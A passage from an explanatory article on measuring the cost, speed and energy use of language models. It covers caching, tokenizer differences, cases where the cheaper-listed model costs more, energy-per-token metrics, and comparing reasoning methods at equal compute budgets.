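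In their example, an agent has a cached task description of 16,000 tokens. It then generates 2,000 tokens of reasoning and an action of 100 tokens. The next call adds 500 tokens of new input, and the model generates 100 more. The server has to process the following number of tokens in that call:

| What the server can reuse | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier prompts and the model's own output | 600 | 700 |
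| Earlier prompts only | 2,700 | 700 |

If the server can reuse the model's own output, keeping the reasoning means processing only the 600 new tokens. Dropping the reasoning leaves a gap in the stored text, so the server has to process the action again. If the server stores only prompts, it has to process the action again either way, and keeping the reasoning adds another 2,000 tokens.

The study's cost model also includes attention, the step in which each new token is compared with all the earlier ones. In its simplest form, a run costs

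C = cN + βQ

where N is the number of tokens processed, Q is the number of token pairs compared, and c and β depend on the design of the model. Keeping old text raises Q for every later token, even if the server never has to process that text again. With both terms included, dropping the reasoning in the example costs 15% more than keeping it under the first rule, while keeping it costs 3.9 times as much as dropping it under the second.

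Wisznia and colleagues then applied the model to recorded runs of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in ScienceWorld, a text simulation where agents carry out grade-school science tasks. The runs in each of the 103 pairs started from the same point, but one kept the earlier reasoning and the other dropped it. The researchers priced these recordings under three cache rules without rerunning Qwen3-8B, so the responses and outcomes stayed the same.

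When the server could reuse the model's own output, it cost 1.74 times as much to drop the reasoning as to keep it. The two options cost about the same when the server could reuse only prompts, and with no reuse, it cost 0.34 times as much to drop the reasoning. The 95% intervals for 1.74 and 0.34 exclude equal cost. Two papers using different servers could therefore correctly report a 74% increase and a 66% saving from the same runs.

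Prompt length is also a poor guide to cost here. In 132 other recordings, the researchers calculated what would happen if the agent kept only its five latest blocks of reasoning. The prompts became 1.6% shorter, but with full reuse the cost rose to about four times that of keeping everything, because each time the agent removed an old block, the server had to reprocess all the text after it. Deleting each block as soon as the agent had finished with it kept the cost within 2% of that of keeping everything.

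These calculations hold the agent's behavior fixed, but an agent that can't see its earlier reasoning may act differently. When the researchers ran agents live on HotpotQA questions, removing earlier reasoning lowered the share of fully correct answers by 9 to 23 percentage points on four models. Costs fell by 8% to 30%, though the uncertainty intervals include zero saving. In ScienceWorld, by contrast, gpt-oss-20b solved 20 of 88 tasks without its earlier reasoning and 3 with it.

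Almost all of the costs in the study are counts of computing operations, which a provider's prices may not follow. One experiment used billed prices to compare two ways of shortening an agent's history: summarizing it automatically and letting the model edit it. Editing cost 0.62 to 1.79 times as much as summarizing, and which method was cheaper varied between sets of tasks. The researchers ran each combination only once, so chance could explain that variation. The reversal in the recorded runs is much stronger evidence, because only the cache rule differed.

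### Why tokens aren't a common unit across models

Every comparison so far was between methods running on the same model. Routing and switching to a cheaper model often involve a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so the same text can produce a different token count.

Developers typically build a tokenizer by starting with small pieces of text and repeatedly merging the pairs that occur most often in a training collection, until the vocabulary reaches the size they want. Text that resembles the collection therefore takes fewer tokens than unusual text of the same length. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) compared ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text. The highest and lowest numbers of characters per token differed by about 20% to 50% for most kinds, including Python code, and by 100% for digits and emojis.

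The common rule that a token is about three quarters of a word is also unreliable. For the 10,000 most frequent English words, Roberts and colleagues measured about 0.6 words per token with the DeepSeek and Mistral tokenizers. For words picked at random from a large English dictionary, the average was between 0.35 and 0.45.

Du, Kang and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller difference in *OckBench*, a benchmark that reports accuracy and output tokens together. They ran several tokenizers over everything one model had written, including long passages of reasoning, for the benchmark's 100 math problems, 60 programming problems and 40 science questions. The total token counts differed by at most 10%. That figure may not hold for other tokenizers, a large body of code or text in another language.

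A new version of a model can also come with a new tokenizer. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it warned that the same input could produce 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. The price per token stayed the same. The programmer Simon Willison counted the tokens in one long system prompt and got 7,335 instead of 5,039, an increase of 46%. OpenRouter's *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* estimates an increase of 32% to 45%, based on traffic from OpenRouter's customers.

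This change came after the tests by Roberts and colleagues, and the most detailed figures for code since then are from a company. Playcode, which sells a coding tool that runs on many models, used the providers' own tokenizers and counting tools on 16 samples of text. Some of its results, relative to OpenAI's current tokenizer:

| Text | Claude, older tokenizer | Claude, newer tokenizer | Gemini Flash |
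|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript code | 1.32 | 1.73 | 1.16 |
| Python code | 1.22 | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| English prose | 1.05 | 1.40 | 1.01 |
| Chinese prose | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.85 |

Playcode tested only one short file per language, and other code could give different ratios. But it checked some of its counts against paid requests, and its figures for code with the older Claude tokenizer fall within the range that Roberts and colleagues measured independently. So the gap for code is probably real and well above 10%.

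Tool definitions, which describe the functions an agent can call, may widen the gap further. *Stop comparing price per million tokens* (Bianconi) found that Claude Opus 4.7 cost 5.3 times as much as GPT-5.4 on requests that relied heavily on tools. Its list price was about twice as high, which implies that it used roughly 2.65 times as many tokens. This is also a company's own measurement.

Differences between languages can be even larger. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) divides the number of tokens in a set of translated sentences by the number in the English originals. With GPT-4's tokenizer, the ratio is 4.8 for Hindi and 5.0 for Marathi. With DeepSeek-V3's, it is 2.8 for Hindi and 3.0 for Marathi. At a fixed price per token, the same content costs more than in English by the same ratio.

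A team can compare list prices across models by counting its own text with each tokenizer and multiplying each price by the relative token count. Playcode estimates that, for a typical coding request, Claude Opus 5's input price of $5 per million tokens is equivalent to $7.50 at OpenAI's token counts. A correction of this size can change which of two similarly priced models is cheaper. It is too small to explain the 26-fold gap in output length that Du and colleagues found between two models of nearly equal accuracy, which comes almost entirely from how much the models write.

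### When the model with the lower price costs more

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, measured how often the model with the lower list price produces the higher bill. The study has two versions with different results. In the first, from March 2026, they gave eight models 11,872 questions from nine benchmarks. These covered competition math (AIME and LiveMathBench), programming (LiveCodeBench), science (GPQA), visual puzzles (ARC-AGI), general knowledge (MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA), open-ended chat (ArenaHard) and expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam). They defined a model's list price as the sum of its input and output prices per million tokens.

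| Model | List price | Thinking tokens (millions) | Total bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | $1.50 | 17.2 | $23 |
| GPT-5 Mini | $2.25 | 23.2 | $53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $3.50 | 208.7 | $643 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $3.60 | 91.6 | $290 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $6.00 | 0.02 | $37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $14.00 | 91.9 | $1,169 |
| GPT-5.2 | $15.75 | 34.1 | $527 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $30.00 | 24.2 | $768 |

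Eight models form 28 pairs, so nine benchmarks give 252 comparisons. In 55 of them, or 21.8%, the model with the lower list price cost more to run. The share ranged from 10.7% on ArenaHard to 32.1% on MMLU-Pro. Which of two models cost more could also depend on the task. GPT-5.2 cost 67% more than Claude Opus 4.6 on SimpleQA, but Opus cost 53% more than GPT-5.2 on AIME.

Thinking tokens explain most of this. On one AIME problem about a lottery, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both found the right answer and gave explanations of similar length. But GPT-5.2 used 461 thinking tokens and Gemini used 11,749, so Gemini cost about 2.5 times as much despite its lower prices. These counts come from the paper's figure. The paper's text gives 562 thinking tokens for GPT-5.2, but that is the length of its visible answer, which together with the 461 thinking tokens makes up the 1,023 output tokens reported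 in the figure.

To test the explanation on all the data, Chen and colleagues set the price of thinking tokens to zero and recalculated every bill. The average number of reversals per benchmark fell from 6.1 to 1.8 out of 28. They also report the change as Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. The average τ between list price and actual cost rose from 0.563 to 0.873 when thinking tokens were excluded from the cost. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 0.357 to 0.857 as reversals fell from nine to two. With 28 pairs and no ties, τ is 1 minus a fourteenth of the number of reversals, so it adds no evidence beyond the reversal count. The test also only removes thinking tokens from the cost calculation. A model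 that had to answer without thinking would probably write different, and often worse, answers.

The paper's most striking cost gap is between models run with different settings. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 despite its lower list price, but the appendix shows that Gemini's thinking was always on, while Haiku ran without extended thinking. Among models that were all thinking, the largest gap the paper highlights is 6.2-fold, between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 on the same benchmark. Gemini was still the more expensive of the two, even though GPT-5.2's list price is 4.5 times as high.

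The paper's table of costs shows that Haiku is also involved in 25 of the 55 reversals. Without it, the share falls to 30 of 189 comparisons, or 16%. Of those 30, 16 come from two pairs with similar list prices, Gemini 3 Flash with Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro charges more than GPT-5.2 for input and less for output, so it isn't clear which has the lower list price overall. Large reversals between thinking models do occur, but they are much less common than one in five. The models also ran at different reasoning-effort settings, with GPT-5.2 on high and GPT-5 Mini on medium.

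The May 2026 revision covers eight models and 12 tasks, including some for agents, and finds reversals in 32% of 336 comparisons. Gemini 3 Flash's list price is 80% lower than GPT-5.4's, but it costs 38% more over all the tasks. Chen and colleagues also replaced the zero-price test with Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a total among its causes by averaging what each cause adds over every possible order of adding them. They name two main causes, thinking tokens and the number of turns an agent takes, which can differ tenfold between models on the same task. The tasks and at least one of the models changed between March and May, so the rise from 21.8% to 32% doesn't mean that reversals became more common.

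The study has two other limits for a team choosing a model. Its first version doesn't use prompt caching, which could lower some bills much more than others. It also analyzes cost separately from accuracy, so it can't show whether a model with a higher bill gave better answers.

OckBench reports accuracy, token counts and costs, although the costs cover only output tokens. GPT-5.4 at medium effort solved 82.0% of the 200 problems for $9.50. DeepSeek-V4-Pro at its highest setting solved 80.0% for $12.60. Its price per output token was about one-seventeenth of GPT-5.4's, but it used 23 times as many tokens. The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash used 26 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 but cost $4.70 and solved 82.5%, one more problem than GPT-5.4. Flash is the least efficient of the three by output tokens but the cheapest, and its accuracy is at least as good as the others'.

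## Time and energy

A provider's bill depends on its prices as well as the work its hardware does. To compare the work itself, researchers have often counted a model's parameters (its weights) or the arithmetic operations it needs, since they can calculate both from the design without running the model. Neither count reliably shows which of two models is faster or uses less electricity.

### Why size, arithmetic and speed disagree

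In *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021), Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues compared several versions of the transformer. The Universal Transformer reuses the same weights in every layer, so it has few parameters but does as much arithmetic as a model with separate weights for each layer. The Switch Transformer stores many blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token only to the best-suited one, so it has many parameters but does little arithmetic. The Universal Transformer gave better results than the Switch Transformer for a given number of parameters, but worse results for a given amount of arithmetic.

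The number of operations can also be a misleading guide to speed, because some operations cannot start until others finish. A network with many narrow layers may need the same number of operations as one with fewer, wider layers, but the GPU can do more of the wide network's operations at once.

*The Framework Tax* (Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) compares the Funnel Transformer with BERT, a language model from 2018. Funnel, which shortens the text as it passes through the layers, needs 42% fewer operations than BERT for similar accuracy and trains 33% faster. But the finished Funnel model ran slower than BERT in the paper's tests.

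They attribute this to a fixed overhead in the software. The computer's main processor launches each operation on the GPU, and a launch takes about as long for a small operation as for a large one. With short inputs, the GPU finishes each operation before the next one arrives. Funnel's shortening steps add launches, which take more time than the reduced arithmetic saves. The same overhead made BERT slower on an A100 than on the older V100 when it processed one text at a time, although the A100's peak speed is 2.75 times as high. Doubling the width of BERT's layers added a great deal of arithmetic but left the running time at about 13.5 milliseconds.

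These were small models with inputs of about 128 tokens, and the overhead matters much less when the GPU has more work. Funnel was also slower than BERT at larger batch sizes, so launches may not fully explain the slowdown. Still, a paper that reports only a reduction in operations hasn't shown that its method saves time.

### Where the runtime formula comes from

The formula for running time in the first section adds a constant time q for each further output token to the prefill time. It follows from counting operations. Suppose a model has l layers and represents each token by h numbers. Narayanan and colleagues calculate that processing a prompt of p tokens takes about this many operations:

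24 × p × h² × l × (1 + p/6h)

The fraction p/6h comes from attention. For OpenAI's davinci, the original GPT-3 model, h is 12,288 and the maximum text length is 2,048 tokens, so the fraction is at most 0.028. Without the fraction, the work is proportional to p.

When the text already has i tokens, generating the next one takes 24 × h² × l × (1 + i/6h) operations. If i/6h is again small, every output token takes about the same amount of work. The model also ran at a steady speed during decode, which makes q constant.

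Prefill time isn't quite proportional to p, because short prompts don't give the GPU enough work to reach full speed. The formula therefore uses a separately measured prefill time for each prompt length.

The approximation is less accurate for long texts. In a model as wide as davinci, i/6h reaches 1.36 at 100,000 tokens, so attention would more than double the arithmetic for each new token.

For the running example, suppose the model reads 10,000 prompt tokens per second and needs 0.02 seconds for each further output token:

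| Method | Correct answers | Prefill | Remaining output | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 80% | 1.00 s | 3.98 s | 5.0 s |
| Retrieval | 76% | 0.15 s | 3.98 s | 4.1 s |
| Compression | 78% | 0.40 s | 11.98 s | 12.4 s |

Compression uses less than half as many tokens as full context and, without caching, costs 36% less. But it takes more than twice as long, even without counting the time to run the compressor. Because it is both slower and less accurate than full context, it is not on the frontier for accuracy and time.

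### Raw, denoised and idealized runtime

Timing a commercial model is harder, because the result also depends on the provider's servers and on how many other people are using them. Narayanan and colleagues use the term "raw runtime" for the time a user experiences. In their tests in late 2022, heavy load could double it. Response times for AI21 Labs' J1-Grande varied so much that it often took longer than the company's J1-Jumbo, a model ten times its size.

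Raw runtime is the right measure for choosing a service to use now. Narayanan and colleagues propose two other measures for researchers who want to know whether a model's design is efficient.

Denoised runtime excludes delays caused by load. The researchers send test queries of fixed sizes to the service several times, keep the shortest time for each size, and fit the formula to those times. The result still depends on the provider's hardware and software.

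Idealized runtime is an estimate of how long each model would take on the same equipment, Nvidia A100 GPUs running the program Megatron. The researchers build a model with the same number and size of layers as the original and fill it with arbitrary weights, since their values don't affect the speed. For each of a few prompt lengths, such as 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens, they time outputs of different lengths and fit a straight line to the results. The line's intercept is the prefill time and its slope is q. They interpolate for prompt lengths in between. This takes under two hours for most models, and they can then use the formula to estimate the time for every question in a benchmark.

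The paper lists the fitted values for four models. For a prompt of 512 tokens and an answer of 100, they give these times:

| Model | Parameters | Denoised | Idealized | A100s needed | GPU-seconds, idealized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 J1-Grande | 17 billion | 2.3 s | 3.9 s | 1 | 4 |
| OpenAI davinci | 175 billion | 3.0 s | 8.2 s | 8 | 66 |
| AI21 J1-Jumbo | 178 billion | 4.4 s | 6.5 s | 8 | 52 |
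| Anthropic v4-s3 | 52 billion | 5.8 s | 5.5 s | 4 | 22 |

Davinci is the second fastest of the four models on OpenAI's servers but the slowest on equal equipment. Narayanan and colleagues also compared accuracy and speed on four tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, answering two sets of questions, and classifying terms of service. Davinci was on the Pareto frontier for all four tasks when they used raw runtimes, but for none when they used idealized runtimes. Its speed came from OpenAI's servers and software, perhaps from caching or better handling of heavy load, and another model on the same servers might have been faster.

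The idealized time is better read as a common basis for comparison than as a lower limit, because the real service for OpenAI's models was faster than the idealized time in 64% of cases. The denoised times are also imperfect, since davinci's prefill appeared to take less time for 1,024 tokens than for 512.

Multiplying idealized runtime by the number of GPUs and the rental price of each gives an idealized cost. Using each GPU's power draw instead of its price gives an idealized energy use. HELM, a framework that tests language models on many tasks, used idealized runtimes to report efficiency.

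The method requires the model's architecture, meaning the number and size of its layers. Narayanan and colleagues had to leave out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI hadn't published theirs, and most leading commercial models today would have to be left out for the same reason. *Breaking the ICE* (Sikand, Mehra and colleagues, 2025) predicts runtime and energy from the number of parameters alone. On 46 open models, its estimates were off by an average of 23% for time and 15% for energy. But it fitted the time per output token to only ten models, and it assumes that the hardware handles one request at a time, with fewer than 10,000 tokens of text. Commercial services handle many requests at once and accept longer texts, and vendors rarely disclose the number of parameters.

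A ranking of methods measured on A100s with one program may not hold on newer chips, or for a method that needs special software to run fast. Users of closed models can measure only raw runtime, and they should measure it many times and at different hours.

### What an energy measurement includes

Energy is power multiplied by time. One watt for one second is a joule, and one watt for an hour is a watt-hour, or 3,600 joules. Most studies measure power with the GPU's built-in sensors, which leaves out the power used by the rest of the machine.

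*TokenPowerBench* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that measures the power used by the main processor and memory as well as the GPUs and, where possible, takes readings from the whole machine's power supply. It labels each reading as prefill or decode, so users can see which part of a request used the energy. GPUs typically account for over 60% of the total. For Google's own services, including host machines, idle capacity and data center overhead brings the total to about 1.7 times the energy of the AI chips alone.

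Measuring different components can change which machine looks more efficient. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) compared Nvidia's GB10, a chip for small desktop computers, with the RTX PRO 6000, a large graphics card. For the same work, the GB10 used 39% less energy than the graphics card when they counted only its GPU, but 3% more when they counted its whole chip package. The second comparison is fairer because the graphics card's reading includes memory, which the GB10's GPU reading leaves out.

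### Energy use in open models

Yang and Armour's study, from October 2026, is the broadest direct comparison of quality and energy. They tested 86 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), ranging from 0.8 billion to 400 billion parameters, on seven benchmarks covering knowledge, science, math, coding, tool use and following instructions. Many can answer with or without thinking, and counting each mode separately gives 134 configurations. They kept the servers full of requests and excluded the start and end of each run from the measurements, because the load was lower then. Their main energy figures cover only the GPUs.

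On AIME, 29 configurations solved at least 80% of the problems. Their energy per correct answer ranged from 1.5 watt-hours for gpt-oss-120b at medium effort to 50 watt-hours for GLM-4.7 with thinking, a 33-fold difference. Part of this difference comes from the hardware, since gpt-oss-120b ran on a single graphics card and GLM-4.7 ran on a server with eight H100s.

But differences nearly as large appear on the same card. Gemma-4-26B-A4B without thinking averaged 79.5 points over the seven benchmarks, while Granite-4.2-30b with thinking averaged 77.6 and used 27 times as much energy. In the main comparison, only 21 of 82 configurations were on the Pareto frontier for score and energy. The others typically used 2.6 to 4.8 times as much energy as a configuration that scored at least as well.

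Token counts are a poor substitute for these measurements. When Yang and Armour ranked pairs of configurations by the number of tokens they generated, 18% to 24% of the pairs were in the wrong order for energy, compared with 50% for random guessing. Much of the agreement between token counts and energy comes from the difference between thinking and answering directly. Turning thinking on multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average, and token counts reflect that increase well. They are less useful for choosing between two thinking models, because the energy per token varies about as much as the number of tokens.

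The effect on the frontier is larger. Across three groups of hardware, only 10 of the 25 configurations on the frontier for score and energy were also on the frontier for score and tokens. The token frontier left out Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which generate many tokens but use little energy for each, and included Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, which generates fairly few tokens but uses about 3 joules for each. OckBench measures efficiency mainly by output tokens, so it would have the same errors.

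Parameter counts predicted energy less well than token counts did, even when they included only the parameters used for each token. Those parameters can be a small fraction of the total. Gemma-4-26B-A4B divides its weights into experts, as the Switch Transformer does, and uses about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token.

### What makes a token use more energy

Larger models use more energy per token because the GPU has to fetch and multiply more weights. Yang and Armour measured 9.8 joules per token for a model with 12 billion active parameters and 33 joules for one with 70 billion, both serving one request at a time on eight H100s.

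Batching matters at least as much. A GPU draws a lot of power even when it is mostly waiting for memory. When Yang and Armour switched from full servers to one request at a time, tokens per second fell by a factor of 11 but power fell only by a factor of 1.5, so each token used 6.6 times as much energy on average. Energy measured on a researcher's otherwise idle machine can therefore be several times too high for a busy service.

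Free memory limits how many requests fit in a batch. On a card with 32 gigabytes, Gemma-3-12B used 23 times as much energy as the much smaller Gemma-4-E2B for nearly the same number of tokens. The difference in size explains only part of the gap in energy use. The larger model's weights take up about 24 gigabytes, which probably leaves too little room for the KV caches of a large batch.

Long texts cause the same problem because they need larger caches. In very long outputs, energy per token was 2.0 to 4.9 times as high for the last tokens as for the first 8,000. By then, the server could run only a fifth to a third as many requests at once, but it still drew 78% to 94% as much power as at the start.

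Energy use ranged from about half to 2.2 times that of the RTX PRO 6000 depending on the hardware, but the models stayed in almost exactly the same order. Storing weights in 8 bits instead of 16 cut energy use by 27% and lowered the average score by only 0.16 points.

Whether compression saves energy can also depend on the load on the server. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) measured the energy Llama 3.1 8B used to process 16 requests at a time, each with a 2,048-token prompt. Generating one token per request took 1,028 joules for the whole batch, and generating 512 took 11,455. An input token therefore took about 0.03 joules and an output token about 1.3, roughly 40 times as much.

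At that ratio, compression in the running example uses 56% more energy than full context, because its answers are three times as long. In a busier service, an output token may need only a few times as much energy as an input token. If the ratio is 3, close to Erdil's estimate for processor time, compression uses 45% less energy than full context. The two methods use the same amount of energy at a ratio of 15.

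Energy is also a small part of what a model costs to run. Yang and Armour estimate that hardware with the speed of one RTX PRO 6000 costs $24,000 to $34,000 and uses $500 to $1,700 of electricity a year. At their price of $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, even an answer that uses 50 watt-hours of GPU energy costs only one cent in electricity. A method that saves energy may therefore save little money unless it also lets the same hardware serve more users.

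### Joules per token, per response and per correct answer

*Position* (2026) treats AI services as factories that turn electricity into tokens and argues that joules per token should become a standard measure, mainly because the power supply increasingly limits what data centers can do. If a site has P watts for its computers and each token takes e joules, it can produce at most P/e tokens per second, however fast its chips are. Halving e doubles that limit without requiring more power.

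Energy per token needs a precise definition. *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2025), an earlier paper in favor of the measure, divides energy by input and output tokens together, while Vellaisamy and colleagues divide it by output tokens only. For a request with 10,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, the second definition gives a figure 51 times as high.

Joules per token can also make a model look efficient for writing too much. Vellaisamy and colleagues divide the energy of a batch into a fixed part F, mostly for reading the prompts, and a part S for each decode step. With B requests that each generate N tokens,

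joules per output token = (F + N × S) / (B × N)

As the answer length N grows, more tokens share the fixed part of the energy, so the energy per token falls while the total rises. With Llama 3.2 1B, 16 requests and prompts of about 4,000 tokens, lengthening answers from 10 to 512 tokens cut the energy per token from 7.46 joules to 0.72 but raised the energy per response from 74 joules to 371. The formula is approximate. It was off by 39% on one measurement for short answers, and in very long answers the energy per token rises again as the cache grows.

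*Position* acknowledges that tokens differ in value and argues that comparisons should hold quality and speed of service fixed. This helps, but joules per token can still mislead. If two models are equally accurate, and one uses 200 tokens per answer at 1 joule each while the other uses 1,000 tokens at 0.5 joules each, the second uses half as much energy per token but 500 joules per answer instead of 200. Joules per response is therefore safer for comparing models, or methods that change the length of the answer, while joules per token is useful for comparing ways of running the same model on the same outputs.

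Wilhelm and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 1B to reason step by step on multiple-choice questions, which multiplied its energy use by 120 to 150. When both models answered directly, an 8-billion-parameter Llama used only 35% to 65% more energy than the small model, and it was more accurate. In computer science, for example, the larger model scored 56% without reasoning, compared with 43% for the small model with reasoning.

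Joules per response ignores whether the answer is right. Vellaisamy and colleagues tested this on MATH-500 by limiting how many thinking tokens a model could use. The last column divides the energy per response by the share of correct answers:

| Model | Thinking limit | Correct | Joules per response | Joules per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64 | 26.0% | 317 | 1,218 |
| Qwen3-8B | 256 | 39.0% | 1,025 | 2,627 |
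| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 68.8% | 2,351 | 3,417 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64 | 9.4% | 641 | 6,816 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 256 | 23.2% | 1,211 | 5,222 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,024 | 38.0% | 3,149 | 8,286 |

The models ran one request at a time on an H100. A busy service would use much less energy per response, but the comparison between limits is still informative. Energy per response is lowest at the lowest limit for both models. Energy per correct answer is lowest at 256 tokens for the DeepSeek model, whose accuracy more than doubles for less than twice the energy. For Qwen3-8B, it is still lowest at 64 tokens, where the model gets three out of four problems wrong. Yang and Armour report score and energy separately because a ratio can favor a model that uses little energy but is rarely right.

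## Comparing methods at equal budgets

When Vellaisamy and colleagues raised the limit on thinking tokens, both of their models answered more questions correctly. Many other ways of using more compute also improve accuracy. If a new method beats an old one but uses more compute, its design may be better, or the extra compute alone may explain the gain. Researchers can find out which by giving the old method the same compute budget.

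### How voting turns spending into accuracy

The simplest way to use more compute is to ask a model the same question several times and take the most common answer. Researchers call this self-consistency, or voting. A model picks its words partly at random, so its attempts differ, but the right answer is often the most common.

Suppose a model has probability p of getting a question right, and all its wrong attempts give the same wrong answer. For an odd number of attempts n, the chance that the majority is right is

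P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. If p is 0.6, five attempts raise the chance of a right answer to 68%, and 21 attempts raise it to 83%. If p is 0.4, they lower it to 32% and 17%. In practice wrong answers vary, so voting can help even when p is below one half, as long as no single wrong answer is more common than the right one.

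Many papers on multi-agent systems, in which several copies of a model exchange messages, compare them only with a single answer from the same model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies to see how much this matters. In one of them, five copies of a model answered a question, read one another's answers and revised their own, a method researchers call debate. These are the averages over 14 combinations of model and benchmark:

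| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0% |
| Debate among five agents | 71.5% |
| Vote over the five agents' first answers | 74.7% |

Debate scored 4.5 points higher than a single answer. A vote on the five answers in the last row, which the agents wrote before reading each other's work, would have been about 3 points more accurate than the debate and used less compute.

Across the nine studies, multi-agent systems beat a single answer in 123 comparisons that also included a repeated-sampling baseline. In 53 of these, the multi-agent system had no advantage over that baseline. Several of the studies set out to test multi-agent systems against stronger baselines, so the share may differ in the wider field.

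### What to hold equal

To compare methods at equal budgets, a researcher first chooses which resource to limit, such as model calls, tokens or dollars. This choice can change which method comes out ahead. The researcher then sets a cap on that resource, runs each method in the best configuration that fits under the cap, and repeats the test with higher and lower caps.

Debate, for example, involves a lot of reading. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, the prompt has c tokens, each answer has ℓ tokens, and from the second round on each agent also reads the others' latest answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that the debate then uses as many tokens as this number of separate answers:

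k = KT + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × ℓ / (c + ℓ)

The debate, with five agents, two rounds, a 300-token prompt, and 300-token answers, makes 10 calls but uses as many tokens as 20 separate answers. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens and nothing is cached, the debate costs about as much as 13 separate answers.

| Resource held equal | Answers the vote gets |
|---|---|
| Calls | 10 |
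| Output tokens | 10 |
| Dollars | 13 |
| Total tokens | 20 |

Comparing debate and voting at equal numbers of calls or output tokens favors debate, because neither measure counts the tokens a model reads. Matching total tokens favors voting. Matching time also favors voting, because all the answers for a vote can be generated at once, while the second round of a debate has to wait for the first.

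The choice matters even more for agents that reread long instructions. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested customer-service agents that read 57 tokens for every token they wrote. If they had held total tokens equal, a team would have lost mostly because each member needs its own copy of the instructions. They therefore matched output tokens, including hidden thinking.

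A company choosing a service should usually compare methods at the same dollar cost, since that is what it pays. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) recommend comparing dollar costs for buyers, but not for researchers who study a model's design, because prices fall over time and differ between providers. They also warn buyers against using substitutes for price, such as the number of active parameters. On one service in June 2024, Mixtral 8x7B cost twice as much as Llama 2 13B, although the two use about the same number of parameters for each token.

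Budgets don't have to match exactly. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that we can conclude an elaborate method has no advantage if a baseline does at least as well on the same budget or a smaller one. To conclude that the elaborate method is better, we need to see it outperform a baseline with at least as large a budget.

In the running example, full context costs $0.0110 per question and gets 80% right, while retrieval costs $0.0025 and gets 76%. If the provider bills the prompt only once when a user asks for several answers, retrieval can produce nine answers for $0.0105. If a vote over those nine reaches 80%, the team has no reason to pay for full context. If the vote falls short, the team should try a tenth answer, which brings the cost to $0.0115, before concluding that full context is a better use of the money. Voting may well fall short, because more attempts don't help if the search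 missed the passage with the answer.

### Early tests against simple baselines

*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) compared seven reasoning methods using five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with the same limit of 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Voting used 20 answers, a debate among six agents over three rounds took 18 calls, and Reflexion, in which a model criticizes its own answer and tries again, took 19. Voting did best on four of five sets of questions and about as well as the others on the fifth, HotpotQA.

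For the first six calls, debate and voting are the same method, because the six agents answer independently. After that, accuracy rose more slowly with debate than with voting. Wang and colleagues measured the variety of answers in each round and found that it fell as the agents read one another's answers. If most agents start out wrong, reading the others' answers tends to spread the mistake.

In Tree-of-Thoughts search, the model proposes several next steps, rates them and continues from the most promising. The search did far better than any other method at equal budgets in one case, GPT-4 on Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24. Voting soon stopped improving there, even with more answers. With GPT-3.5, voting beat the search by a wide margin. The search needs a large budget and a model that can judge its own steps.

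Kapoor and colleagues ran three published coding agents on HumanEval. LDB debugs its code, LATS explores alternatives, and Reflexion reflects on its failures. The researchers also built very simple baselines that use the example tests supplied with each problem. "Retry" runs the model again, up to five times, until its code passes the tests. "Warming" does the same but raises the temperature a little each time. "Escalation" starts with a small model and moves to a larger one after each failure.

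Warming was about as accurate as the best of the published agents. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times as much. None of the papers on these agents had compared them with baselines like warming, so nobody could tell whether debugging and reflection had helped or whether simply trying again would have worked as well. Kapoor and colleagues leave open whether the more elaborate agents do better on harder programming tasks.

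Kapoor and colleagues also tried to lower cost and raise accuracy at the same time. DSPy, a tool that improves prompts automatically, adds as many as eight worked examples to each prompt, and the user pays for them in every request. Kapoor and colleagues changed the search to prefer fewer and shorter examples, and let it adjust the temperature and the formatting instructions. On HotpotQA, this cut the cost per task by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama 3 70B, with similar accuracy. The search itself costs money, but the savings covered it after 1,350 tasks. The test used only 200 questions and checked whether the agent found the right documents, not whether it answered correctly.

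### One agent against several at equal thinking tokens

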